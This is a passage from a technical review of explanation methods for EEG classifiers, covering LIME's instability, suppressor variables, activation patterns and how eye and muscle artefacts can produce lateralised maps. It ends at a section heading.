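Researchers have known about LIME's instability for years. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, looked at how much an explanation E changes when the input x changes slightly. They searched the inputs x′ near x for the largest value of:

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

LIME's explanations were steady for a linear classifier but varied a lot for a neural network. Adding faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit hardly changed the network's predicted probability but dramatically changed LIME's map. Some change in explanations between similar inputs may be correct, though, since the network can rely on different features for each input.

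LIME's explanations can vary even when the input stays the same. *S-LIME* (2021) describes running LIME 100 times on one breast-cancer case, with 1,000 copies each time. Only three features consistently appeared in the top five. *OptiLIME* (2020) attributes this kind of variation mainly to the random drawing of copies.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced the problem to the weights LIME gives the copies. With 20 features and a narrow neighbourhood (a width of 0.25 in the paper's formula), a copy that lacks one feature has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that lacks half of them about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about 2 copies in 100,000 lack one feature or none. The copies therefore barely affect the fit, and LIME's penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. On one photograph, two runs with 16,384 copies each produced explanations that overlapped by less than 40%, and the surrogate's R-squared was close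 to zero.

Tan and colleagues propose drawing copies in proportion to the weights, so that every copy counts equally. Another version adds small amounts of noise to the original input, so it also needs no replacement value. However, their formula measures distance by the number of missing features, whereas the default image settings that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed use the share missing, which keeps the weights far larger. Their diagnosis applies to narrow neighbourhoods and probably doesn't explain every unstable result.

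A narrower neighbourhood can also make explanations less stable in a way that better sampling can't fix. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the explanations of a noise-based version of LIME can change between neighbouring inputs. The limit is proportional to the classifier's steepest slope divided by the size of the noise, so halving the noise doubles the limit.

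### Three newer repairs

According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), poor fidelity can come from bad sampling or from a surrogate that is too simple. Recent methods address one or both of these problems.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It draws copies inside a ball around the input and fits a piecewise-linear surrogate that can bend at chosen points. Its typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's across five datasets. Most of the reduction seems to come from the sampling, because LEMON, an older method that uses the same ball with a linear surrogate, cut the error by 47%. The bends removed about a third of the remaining error.

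Bouyahia and Kalogeratos keep LIME's sampling but replace the weighted sum with a neural decision tree. They first fit an ordinary decision tree, which splits the copies by yes-or-no questions such as "is this value above 3?". They then convert it into a small neural network with gradual splits instead of hard ones, and adjust the splits to match the classifier more closely.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a little noise to the input, then searches for the smallest further change that flips the predicted category. From there, it searches for the smallest change that flips the category back. The two resulting points lie just on either side of the classifier's decision boundary, and *ABLE* trains a linear surrogate on many such pairs.

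The table gives averages over each paper's datasets and models. For ABLE, it uses the version with the highest fidelity.

| Method | Fit, LIME | Fit, new method | Repeatability, LIME | Repeatability, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural decision tree | R² 0.51 | R² 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ABLE | R² 0.50 | R² 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On the California house prices, the neural tree raised R-squared from 0.297 to 0.960, but on another housing dataset the ordinary linear surrogate did better (0.865 against 0.713). On handwritten digits, the tree lowered repeatability from 0.980 to 0.816. A flexible surrogate can match the classifier more closely, but it also fits chance features of each random sample, which can make it less repeatable.

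The papers also use "stability" to mean different things. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compare explanations of the same input across repeated runs, while Khadka and colleagues compare the top five features before and after slightly changing the input. Shrestha and colleagues measure how much the surrogate's error varies between inputs, which doesn't test whether the feature scores repeat.

Khadka and colleagues scored each method on copies from its own neighbourhood, so the fidelity scores for LIME and ABLE measure how well they match the classifier in different regions. Given Burger's results, it is hard to know how much of ABLE's gain in fidelity would remain if both methods were scored on the same copies. GLIME scored 0.502 in this comparison, the same as LIME, even though it was designed partly to improve local fidelity.

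All three papers used tabular datasets rather than EEG, and these had far fewer features than the emotion study, which probably had 2,000 to 50,000. ABLE might have a particular problem with EEG, because the smallest change to the input that flips a network's prediction can be a faint pattern that doesn't resemble brain activity.

### What a better fit is good for

A more flexible surrogate can represent interactions that LIME's weighted sum misses, so it can copy the classifier more accurately. But the researcher still needs one number per electrode to draw a map, and with a more complicated surrogate, they have to make new choices about how to calculate that number.

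HF-LIME could give a feature a score of zero even though the surrogate fits perfectly and the feature matters everywhere. It builds its bent lines from pairs of pieces, one that rises to the right of the bend and one that rises to the left. A straight line with a slope of 0.2 therefore has a coefficient of +0.2 on the right-hand piece and −0.2 on the left-hand piece. Shrestha and colleagues don't specify how they combine each feature's coefficients, but if they add them, the score is zero.

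Better fidelity also doesn't show that the classifier relies on the brain activity it is meant to detect. Burger points out that a surrogate can faithfully reproduce a model's mistakes. If a network sorts trials by the brain's response to an arrow on the screen, a perfect surrogate will reproduce that too.

### Do other methods pick the same electrodes?

In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) applied LIME and five other attribution methods to five large networks pretrained on EEG. To check each method's ranking of the electrodes, they replaced one electrode's signal at a time with its mean and recorded how far the network's output fell. The table shows the rank correlation between LIME's scores and these drops for networks that separate normal from abnormal hospital recordings. A value of 1 means that both put the electrodes in the same order.

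| Network | Normal | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| EEGMamba | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| EEGPT | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| BIOT | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LaBraM | 0.03 | 0.22 |

LIME's ranking was nearly perfect for CBraMod on abnormal recordings and poor for the same network on normal ones. The paper's table names one person for each class, so these figures may come from only two people. A low value doesn't prove that LIME was wrong, because masking one electrode has little effect when a neighbour carries the same signal. Ma and Wang suggest that some of the networks may not have learned meaningful spatial patterns. The details of the masking must matter as well, because occlusion, which itself works by masking parts of the input, ranged from 0.99 for EEGMamba to −0.41 for BIOT on normal recordings.

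LIME performed even less consistently when ranking time segments instead of electrodes. Ma and Wang tested this by dividing recordings of one type of abnormal discharge into segments. The correlation for LIME was 0.80 for CBraMod and −0.30 for EEGMamba, but with only five segments, a random ranking would reach 0.80 or more about 7% of the time.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, compared five methods, not including LIME, on networks that detect depression. The networks classified 91% of people correctly, using 19-electrode recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. Across the methods combined, the highest-ranked electrodes were T6, O2, F4, Fz and T4. All are on the right except Fz, which is on the midline.

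Šarčević and Frid used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between explanation methods. Tau compares how two methods order every pair of electrodes, and 19 electrodes make 171 pairs. Integrated Gradients and GradCAM had a tau of 0.93, so they ordered about 6 pairs differently. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, had a tau of 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, so it ordered about 50 pairs differently from each of them.

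The close agreement between Integrated Gradients and GradCAM is weaker evidence than it looks. GradCAM doesn't score electrodes precisely, so the team supplemented it with a method that multiplies each input value by the network's gradient. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does much the same, but averages the gradient along a path from zero to the input. If the GradCAM ranking relied on that supplement, the two rankings were bound to agree because their formulas are closely related. The agreement with permutation, at 0.87 to 0.89, is better evidence because permutation scrambles each electrode's signal and uses no gradients.

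Ma and Wang's results for depression look different. They trained their CBraMod network on another dataset, and Integrated Gradients gave the highest positive scores for depression to C3, C4, F3, F4 and F8. Only F4 is on both lists, yet both papers describe their maps as broadly consistent with earlier research on depression. The conflict may arise partly because Šarčević and Frid ranked electrodes by absolute values, so electrodes that count strongly against depression would also rank high. O2 and T6 had some of the most negative scores for depression in Ma and Wang's network.

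Two methods can also agree overall but disagree about one signal. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), two related methods ranked the channels of sleep recordings in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93). But they agreed least about the pattern of scores within the pulse channel, which one of them ranked second over the whole dataset.

### What an EEG paper should report

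A reader needs four things to judge the LIME scores behind a map:

- Local fit. R-squared and D on new copies, both close to the trial and over the whole neighbourhood, with the spread across trials as well as the average.
- Spread over random seeds. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* repeats each explanation ten times, which seems a reasonable minimum. For a claim about lateralisation, the number to report is the difference between the two sides in each run.
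- Neighbourhood width. The setting and the distance formula, plus the result at half and double the width, since width can change which electrodes score highly.
- Replacement value. The signal that stood in for a removed electrode, or the distribution of new values, and the result with at least one alternative.

For the emotion study, ten runs on all 180 validation trials with 5,000 copies each would require 9 million outputs from the network, which takes little compute for a network of that size. Suppose the right side scored 0.05 higher than the left on average for joy. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, random sampling would be unlikely to explain it. With a standard deviation of 0.06, a single run would favour the left about one time in five. These standard deviations don't measure differences between people, so the paper would also have to report how much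 the result varies across participants.

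## Can an electrode matter to the classifier and carry no signal about the task?

Yes, a classifier can use an electrode that records nothing about the task to cancel noise in another electrode. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. LIME's map can highlight this electrode even when the surrogate fits closely and gives the same scores on every run, so the checks in the last section would not reveal that the electrode carries no signal about the task.

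### Two electrodes and one signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example. Let s be a signal that differs between two categories, and let d be unrelated noise, such as the heartbeat. The left electrode records s + d, and the right electrode records only d. A classifier can recover the signal exactly by subtraction:

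left − right = (s + d) − d = s

The weights are +1 for the left electrode and −1 for the right, but the right electrode contains no information about the task. A classifier that received only its signal could do no better than guess. A researcher could still mistake the weights for a textbook contrast between the hemispheres, and even cite as support the ipsilateral rise in power that some people show during motor imagery.

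The right electrode is useful only in combination with the left. If the left electrode reads 5, s could have many values, but if we also know that the right reads 4, s must be 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as a case of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes (here s and d) become related once we fix the value of something they both affect.

A suppressor differs from a confounder, which influences both an input and the category and so makes that input informative. In image recognition, a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one category is a confounder. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that an uninformative watermark could be a suppressor if it overlaps the object, because the best classifier would use the watermark by subtracting it from the object.

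In EEG, the noise could also be a change in the person's state. If drowsiness raises a rhythm's power at both C3 and C4, a classifier can use the power at C4 to correct for the rise at C3.

The weights don't reveal which electrode carries the signal. In each row of this table, left minus right equals s:

| Left electrode records | Right electrode records | Best weights | Where the signal is |
|---|---|---|---|
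| s + d | d | +1, −1 | Left only |
| d | d − s | +1, −1 | Right only |
| d + s/2 | d − s/2 | +1, −1 | Both |

The classifier is the same in all three cases, so a version of LIME that measures slopes would give the same scores. As Haufe and colleagues note, two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the electrodes carries the signal.

A suppressor's weight can also be positive and large. In another of their examples, the best linear classifier gives both electrodes positive weights, and the uninformative electrode's weight is twice the informative one's. The informative electrode alone correlates with the category at 0.83, and the weighted sum of both electrodes correlates at 0.92.

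### From weights to activation patterns

A classifier's weights describe how to extract the signal from the electrodes, which Haufe and colleagues call a backward model. A forward model goes from the signal to the electrodes. Its coefficients form the activation pattern, which shows how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears at each electrode. Weights have to both amplify the signal and cancel noise, so a map of them mixes the two effects.

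For a linear classifier with one output, the activation pattern a follows from the weights:

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

Here w is the list of weights, ŝ is the classifier's output, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each electrode's signal and the covariance of each pair. In the first example, let s have a variance of 1 and d a variance of 4. The left electrode then has a variance of 5, the right has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4 because they share d. Multiplying the matrix by the weights gives:

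left: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

right: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The output's variance is 1, so the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the task signal on the left only. Each entry is proportional to the covariance between an electrode's signal and the classifier's output, so a researcher can estimate it from real trials without altering any recordings.

A poor classifier can give a misleading pattern. If the weights were 1 and −0.8, some noise would remain in the output, and the same multiplication would give 1.8 and 0.8, as if the right electrode carried almost half as much signal as the left. Haufe and colleagues suggest using the classifier's accuracy to judge whether its pattern is worth interpreting, and by that standard the emotion network is a poor candidate.

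The weights are proportional to the pattern if the electrodes are uncorrelated and equally variable. Data can be transformed to meet both conditions before training, which is called whitening. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) studies whether this reduces the credit that suppressors receive. In the two-electrode example, the form of whitening that changes the signals least gives weights of 0.83 and −0.55. The right side's score falls, but only to two thirds of the left's, and each new feature is now a mixture of both electrodes.

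Haufe and colleagues tested their remedy on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44, while the patterns obtained by converting weights correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers also gave large weights to an area that contained no task signal. These weights were very stable across datasets, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed the error.

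They also analysed a real recording of someone resting with eyes closed, and extracted five components of the alpha rhythm from 59 electrodes. For all five, the largest weights were at central electrodes, where a reader would expect motor activity, although three of the components came from the back of the head. For each component, a single source in the brain could reproduce the activation pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but the weights only poorly (0.27 to 0.56).

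### How LIME treats a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how a range of explanation methods treat a similar pair of inputs. The first input is the category (+1 or −1) plus noise, and the second is only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio:

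w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂

The suppressor has a weight of zero only if the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated. With values from one of the paper's figures (a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5), the suppressor's weight is −1.01 times the informative input's, so it is slightly larger in magnitude.

LIME approximates the weights of a linear classifier, so it assigns weight to the suppressor too. Matching the classifier more closely doesn't remove this weight. In the two-electrode example, the only weighted sum that matches the classifier perfectly gives the right electrode a weight of −1.

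Tests that remove an input have the same limitation. Setting the right electrode's signal to zero raises the classifier's mean squared error from 0 to 4, and setting the left's to zero raises it to 5, so the right electrode looks almost as important as the left. Wilming and colleagues proved that two common tests of this kind, deleting an input and shuffling its values, assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noises are correlated.

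The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero, including the activation pattern, all use the correlations in the training data. However, using these correlations is not enough, because a version of SHAP that takes them into account still gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods on 100 simulated datasets of small images. Each image had a signal in two corners on the left and a distractor in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained no information about the category. The team measured how well each method ranked informative pixels above uninformative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate, while activation patterns came close to 1. The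 team had averaged the absolute LIME scores over all validation images, much as EEG researchers average over trials to make a head map. Averaging did not remove the false scores, because the classifier uses the suppressor in the same way every time.

These datasets are artificial and the classifiers are linear. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields, and they recommend simulations that resemble the data being studied. EEG data seem likely to contain suppressors, because volume conduction and a common reference both add shared noise to the electrodes.

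### PatternLocal

The activation pattern in its original form requires a linear classifier, and it describes a whole dataset rather than one trial. PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, extends the idea to LIME. It first fits an ordinary LIME surrogate to one trial. It then takes real recordings from the training data, gives more weight to those that resemble the trial, and measures how each input varies with the surrogate's output:

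aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Here xⱼ is the value of input j, ỹ is the surrogate's output, and λ is a penalty that stabilises the result. The covariance and variance both use the closeness weights. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true category because using the true category would explain the task rather than the classifier.

They illustrate the method with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The category depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, a form of the XOR problem. The best classifier uses the sign of this product:

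(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

The classifier needs x₃ to remove the noise from the other two inputs. Near any trial, the slopes of the product are s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is −1, the slopes are −1, 2 and 3, so a local linear explanation gives the highest score to x₃, the suppressor.

PatternLocal applies the surrogate −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ to real data. The noise terms cancel (−d − 2d + 3d = 0), so the surrogate's output doesn't vary with d. The suppressor x₃ then gets a score of zero, while the scores for x₁ and x₂ stay in the ratio −1 to 2.

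However, this result depends on a wide neighbourhood. The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but within a small neighbourhood the inputs vary almost independently, and the covariances no longer show that they share noise. In the two-electrode example, let both signals follow bell curves, and let the weights for closeness follow a bell curve with standard deviation h. The size of the right electrode's score, relative to the left's, is then:

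1 / (1 + h²/4)

This is 4% for h = 10 and 50% for h = 2, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. As h shrinks further, the scores return to LIME's. Researchers who use PatternLocal therefore have to choose between a more local explanation and better protection from suppressors.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on synthetic images that combined block shapes with noise. With smooth noise, background pixels became suppressors. PatternLocal generally found the informative pixels better than other explanation methods when the category depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes could move and rotate. In a smaller test on the two-shape task, the other methods got worse as the share of smooth noise increased, while PatternLocal stayed stable.

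When the shapes could move and the noise was smooth, though, the Sobel and Laplace filters did as well as PatternLocal or better. These simple edge detectors don't use the classifier, so their success shows that the benchmark measures whether a map marks the informative pixels, not whether it describes the network.

The team also had a network classify artificial lesions in brain scans as regular or irregular in shape. The table shows the earth mover's distance between each map and the true lesions, so lower is better.

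| Method | All scores | Only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.276 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal and LIME were the worst of nine methods. PatternLocal came first only when the team kept just the highest scores. Even then, 83% of its total score lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied far more from scan to scan. Part of PatternLocal's error comes from scoring whole patches of the image, which don't follow the outlines of the lesions.

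Neither benchmark involves EEG. The team also tuned the neighbourhood width on images where they knew which pixels were informative, and EEG researchers rarely have the equivalent information about their data. PatternLocal does suit EEG in one respect, because it works best when inputs line up from one example to the next, as electrodes do.

### Does the classifier "use" the right electrode?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations that credit suppressors can't straightforwardly be used to check a classifier against expert knowledge. They propose that an explanation method should give an input a nonzero score only if the input is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. If a method lacks this property, an expert who knows that the right hemisphere isn't involved in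 the task might reject a classifier that works as well as possible, and a less certain expert might wrongly conclude that the hemisphere is involved.

The obvious reply is that the classifier does use the right electrode, so an explanation that leaves it out is wrong about the classifier. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend a similar view about correlated inputs in general. They compare interventional Shapley values, which are calculated by changing inputs independently, with observational ones, which preserve the correlations between inputs. When they trained a linear model to predict deaths without giving it body mass index, the observational method still assigned importance to body mass index, because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

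Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, changing the inputs ranked highest by the interventional version lowered the predicted risk much more than changing those ranked highest by the observational version. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational version found more of those 40 genes. They call the interventional version true to the model and the observational version true to the data, and they prefer the interventional version for most uses of explainable AI.

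Neither version solves the suppressor problem. If the signals in the two-electrode example follow bell curves, then on a trial with s = 1 and d = 0, the observational version gives 0.6 to the left electrode and 0.4 to the right.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for the right electrode's signal to change. If the heartbeat gets stronger, d rises at both electrodes but the classifier's output stays the same. If someone edits only the right electrode's recording, or that electrode comes loose, the output changes. So the output depends on the right electrode's recording but not on the heartbeat that the electrode picks up. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

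They also accept that people need different explanations for different purposes. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model relies on, including suppressors. A doctor who wants to know whether a model relies on biologically relevant signals also needs information about the data.

Adding a third electrode beside the left one shows how the two kinds of explanation differ. The new electrode records s plus some noise of its own, and the classifier does not use it because it can already recover s perfectly from the other two.

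| Electrode | Records | Weight | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | s + d | +1 | 1 |
| Right | d | −1 | 0 |
| Left neighbour | s + other noise | 0 | 1 |

Claims about how the classifier works must be based on its weights, which show that it subtracts the right electrode's signal from the left's and does not use the neighbour's. The activation pattern would give the wrong answer for two of the three electrodes. For a neural network, LIME scores can only partly replace the weights, because they leave out the network's internal steps.

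A claim about the brain should be based on the activation pattern, which shows the signal at both left electrodes and not at the right one. Judging by the weights would give the wrong answer for two of these three electrodes. The activation pattern still doesn't identify the source of the signal, because it would also highlight electrodes that pick up the brain's response to an arrow on the screen.

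The statistical association property has its own weakness when inputs interact. In the XOR example, x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the category, just like x₃, because only the combination of s₁ and s₂ matters. Applied strictly, the property would therefore require a score of zero for all three inputs, even though x₁ and x₂ carry the signals that determine the category. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always be possible to separate inputs related to the target from unrelated ones in nonlinear problems.

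The claim that a network uses a lateralised brain process is about both the network and the brain, so testing it requires both columns of the table. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the inputs that both kinds of explanation highlight, but that would leave just the left electrode and hide the subtraction. Reporting the two columns side by side would show the subtraction, and an electrode with a large weight and a pattern near zero would probably be a suppressor.

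One could estimate the second column from the two-hemisphere emotion study's existing recordings by calculating the covariance between the signal strength at each electrode and the network's probability of joy over the 180 validation trials. This would miss interactions, but it would show whether signal strength at the right-side electrodes with high LIME scores for joy varies with the network's output at all.

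## Can eye movements or muscles produce a lateralised map?

The activation patterns in the last section show which electrodes pick up a task signal, but that signal may not come from the brain. The eyes, the muscles of the head and the heart also produce voltages on the scalp, which EEG researchers call artefacts. A classifier can use an artefact that varies with the task. If that artefact is also stronger on one side of the head, or has opposite signs on the two sides, an accurate explanation of the classifier could be lateralised too.

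### How eyes and muscles reach the electrodes

The cornea, at the front of the eye, is positively charged relative to the retina at the back. When someone looks left, both corneas turn left, so the voltage rises at electrodes near the left temple and falls near the right. *Combining EEG and eye tracking* (Plöchl, Ossandón and König, 2012) measured this in 14 people who looked from point to point on a screen. Doubling the size of a horizontal eye movement roughly doubled the voltage shift, and looking left produced the mirror image of looking right.

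A blink adds a different artefact, mostly at the front of the head, because the eyelid slides over the cornea and connects it electrically to the skin. The muscles that turn the eyes also produce a brief spike at the start of each movement. Its size depends little on how far the eyes move, so it can contaminate a recording even when the person seems to be staring at a fixed point.

Muscle activity is faster than the voltage shifts from a turning eye. *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* (Muthukumaraswamy, 2013) gives a range of about 20 to 300 Hz, with a peak at 30–40 Hz for the muscle that wrinkles the forehead and 50–60 Hz for the masseter, a chewing muscle. At electrodes over the temples, muscle activity can reach 100 microvolts, while brain activity at these frequencies can be below 1 microvolt. Large bursts are easy to find and delete, but small ones can remain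 in recordings that look clean.

The clearest evidence that muscle activity contaminates EEG comes from experiments in which researchers temporarily paralysed people's muscles with a drug. Without the drug, EEG power was about five times higher at 40 Hz and ten times higher at 80 Hz. The contamination was strongest at the edge of the electrode cap, but it also reached electrodes near the centre of the head.

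### When the eyes follow the task

In some experiments, the cue can draw people's eyes to the side of the hand they are asked to use. In the *EEG Motor Movement/Imagery Dataset*, from the online archive PhysioNet, a target appears on the left or right of the screen, and the participant opens and closes the fist on that side, or imagines doing so, until the target disappears. Anyone who looks at the target therefore moves their eyes left on left-hand trials and right on right-hand trials. An arrow can have a similar effect. *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* (2025) finds signs that people in another widely used motor imagery dataset blinked and glanced towards the tip of the arrow.

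Eye movements alone can be almost enough to classify EEG trials. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from a study that had reported 94% accuracy at identifying which of ten characters a person was writing. Participants looked at each character as they wrote it in its own box on a tablet, so their gaze differed between characters. Using only one EEG component, which represented horizontal eye movement, the team reached 85.6% accuracy. The classifier also failed to generalise between copies of the letter L in different boxes, which suggests that it relied more on where people were looking than on how they moved their hand.

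Even small eye movements can be enough. *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations* reports an attempt to use magnetic recordings of the brain to identify which pattern a person was remembering. Participants made small eye movements that varied with the pattern, and identifying the pattern from gaze position alone gave very similar results to using the brain recordings.

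Plöchl and colleagues removed or greatly reduced eye-movement artefacts by splitting the EEG into statistically independent components and deleting those that varied more during eye movements. That may be enough for a researcher who averages many trials, but a classifier can learn from any artefacts that remain, and Ravishankar and colleagues argue that classifiers will almost always do so. They recommend changing the experiment instead, for example by having people look at a fixed cross while they write.

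### Muscles in the emotion study

In the two-hemisphere emotion study, everyone watched an avatar, so there was no cue on the left or right to draw their eyes. The network's input also lacked the direction of a glance, because left and right glances produce shifts in the EEG signal that differ only in sign, and a magnitude spectrum omits the sign.

Muscles are a more likely source of lateralisation than eye movements, because participants made a different face for each category and the filtered recordings still included the frequencies where the forehead muscle's signal is strongest. Neither paper by Freire-Obregón and colleagues describes removing eye or muscle signals or testing for them.

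EEG recorded while people make facial expressions contains information about the face. For *Brain2Face*, Martínez Martínez, Dünkel and colleagues (2026) recorded six men with 64 electrodes while cameras filmed them making 75 facial expressions. The team trained a network for each person to reconstruct the face from the EEG, then retrained it with one group of electrodes set to zero. For expressions that had appeared in training, the error in the network's description of the expression rose by 9% when the ten temporal electrodes were zeroed, but by only 1–3% when the frontal, occipital or motor electrodes were zeroed instead. The temporal electrodes lie close to a chewing muscle, but this experiment can't separate muscle signals from brain signals. For expressions that hadn't appeared in training, zeroing the frontal electrodes slightly improved the result. The team suggests that movement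 artefacts at the front of the head are less consistent from one expression to another.

If muscles produced the emotion study's maps, the maps could point to the wrong hemisphere. *Facial Asymmetry and Emotional Expression* (2011) notes that each hemisphere has more control over the muscles on the opposite side of the face. The forehead is a partial exception, because both hemispheres control each side of it. If people smiled more strongly on the right side of the face, muscle activity would be stronger at F8 and T4, which are on the right. The map for joy would then highlight the right side, although the stronger command came from the left hemisphere.

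The published results don't show whether eye movements or muscles produced the lateralised map. The high-scoring electrodes are often at the edge of the cap, where muscle signals are strongest. The 2025 paper names 13 high-scoring electrodes across joy, anger, sadness and fear, and nine of them are in the outer ring. However, 10 of the network's 18 scalp electrodes are in that ring, so a random selection of 13 would include about seven from it.

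The timing is also ambiguous. In the 2024 paper, networks trained on short intervals did best near the start and end of the trial. People began with a neutral face, so their faces may have moved most at the start and end. But the start is also when the brain first responds to the avatar.

The team could learn more from the scores it already has, because LIME scored each frequency before these scores were averaged. Muscle activity is weak below about 15 Hz. If the right side's advantage for joy came only from higher frequencies, that would point towards muscles, though brain rhythms also extend above 15 Hz. If the advantage were just as strong at lower frequencies, muscles would be a poor explanation. Retraining the network on only the frequencies below 15 Hz would be a stronger test, because LIME's scores for single frequencies are so noisy.

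### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The most informative study of this problem is about left and right fists. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, explained the outputs of LaBraM, a network with 5.8 million parameters that its developers had pretrained on about 2,500 hours of EEG. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.)

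They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Bang and Lee applied to hand imagery. Unlike LIME, it reads the network's internal weights and activations. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, each layer passes its relevance back to the layer before it. In the basic form of LRP, the relevance R of unit i is:

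Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and the sum over k covers all the units that feed into j. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives +4 from F7 and −1 from F8, for a total of 3. F7 then gets 6 × 4/3 = 8 and F8 gets 6 × (−1/3) = −2, which still add up to 6. LRP needs special rules for LaBraM's attention layers, which combine information from different electrodes and times. The final map doesn't show the intermediate steps LRP used to calculate it.

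### The heartbeat check

The team first tried LRP on a task where they knew what the map should show. The heart's electrical field reaches the scalp and is strongest at the electrodes nearest the heart. They trained LaBraM to detect the sharp peak of each heartbeat from the EEG alone, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 75%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each category, so guessing gives 50%. LRP placed all the relevance at Iz, the electrode nearest the heart, low on the back of the head.

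This is good evidence that LRP can find an electrode with a distinctive signal. It would be stronger if the team had shown that the network fails without Iz, since the heart's field reaches other electrodes too. The check is also easier than the fist task, where LRP has to distinguish overlapping signals from the hand area, the face area and the eyes.

### Left fist or right fist?

For the fist task, the team used PhysioNet recordings from 106 people, both real and imagined movements, and tested each network on people it hadn't trained on. They trained LaBraM in three ways, with five runs of each:

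| Training | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (all pretrained weights can change) | 62.5% |
| From scratch (random starting weights) | 51.0% |
| Frozen (only the new output layers can change) | 50.2% |

Two of the five fine-tuned runs exceeded 70%. The other three did about as well as the networks in the last two rows, so they had learned something about the people in the training data that didn't carry over to new people.

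In the unsuccessful runs, relevance was concentrated at electrodes near the eyes, such as Fp1, AF7 and AF8. The team attributes this to eye movements towards the target. The successful runs had lateralised maps, as one would hope for a task about left and right hands, but the highest relevance was at the outermost temporal electrodes. These are nearer to brain regions linked to eye movements and the face than to the hand area. Across all 15 runs, higher relevance at FT7, above the left temple, went with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.83).

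The explanation for the unsuccessful runs seems incomplete. The eye's charge works the same way in everyone, so if most people looked at the target, a network that detected gaze direction should also have worked on new people. A network that fails on new people has more likely memorised something else at those electrodes, such as blinks that happened to be more common on one person's left-hand trials. Gaze is a better candidate for the successful runs, because FT7 and T9 are close to the left temple, and Plöchl and colleagues used an electrode at the temple to illustrate horizontal eye movements.

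The temporal electrodes could therefore have picked up the electric field of the turning eyes, the brain activity that controls the eyes or face, or activity from the hand area that had spread through the head. Only the last would support the claim that the network detects hand movement.

### Retraining without the suspect electrodes

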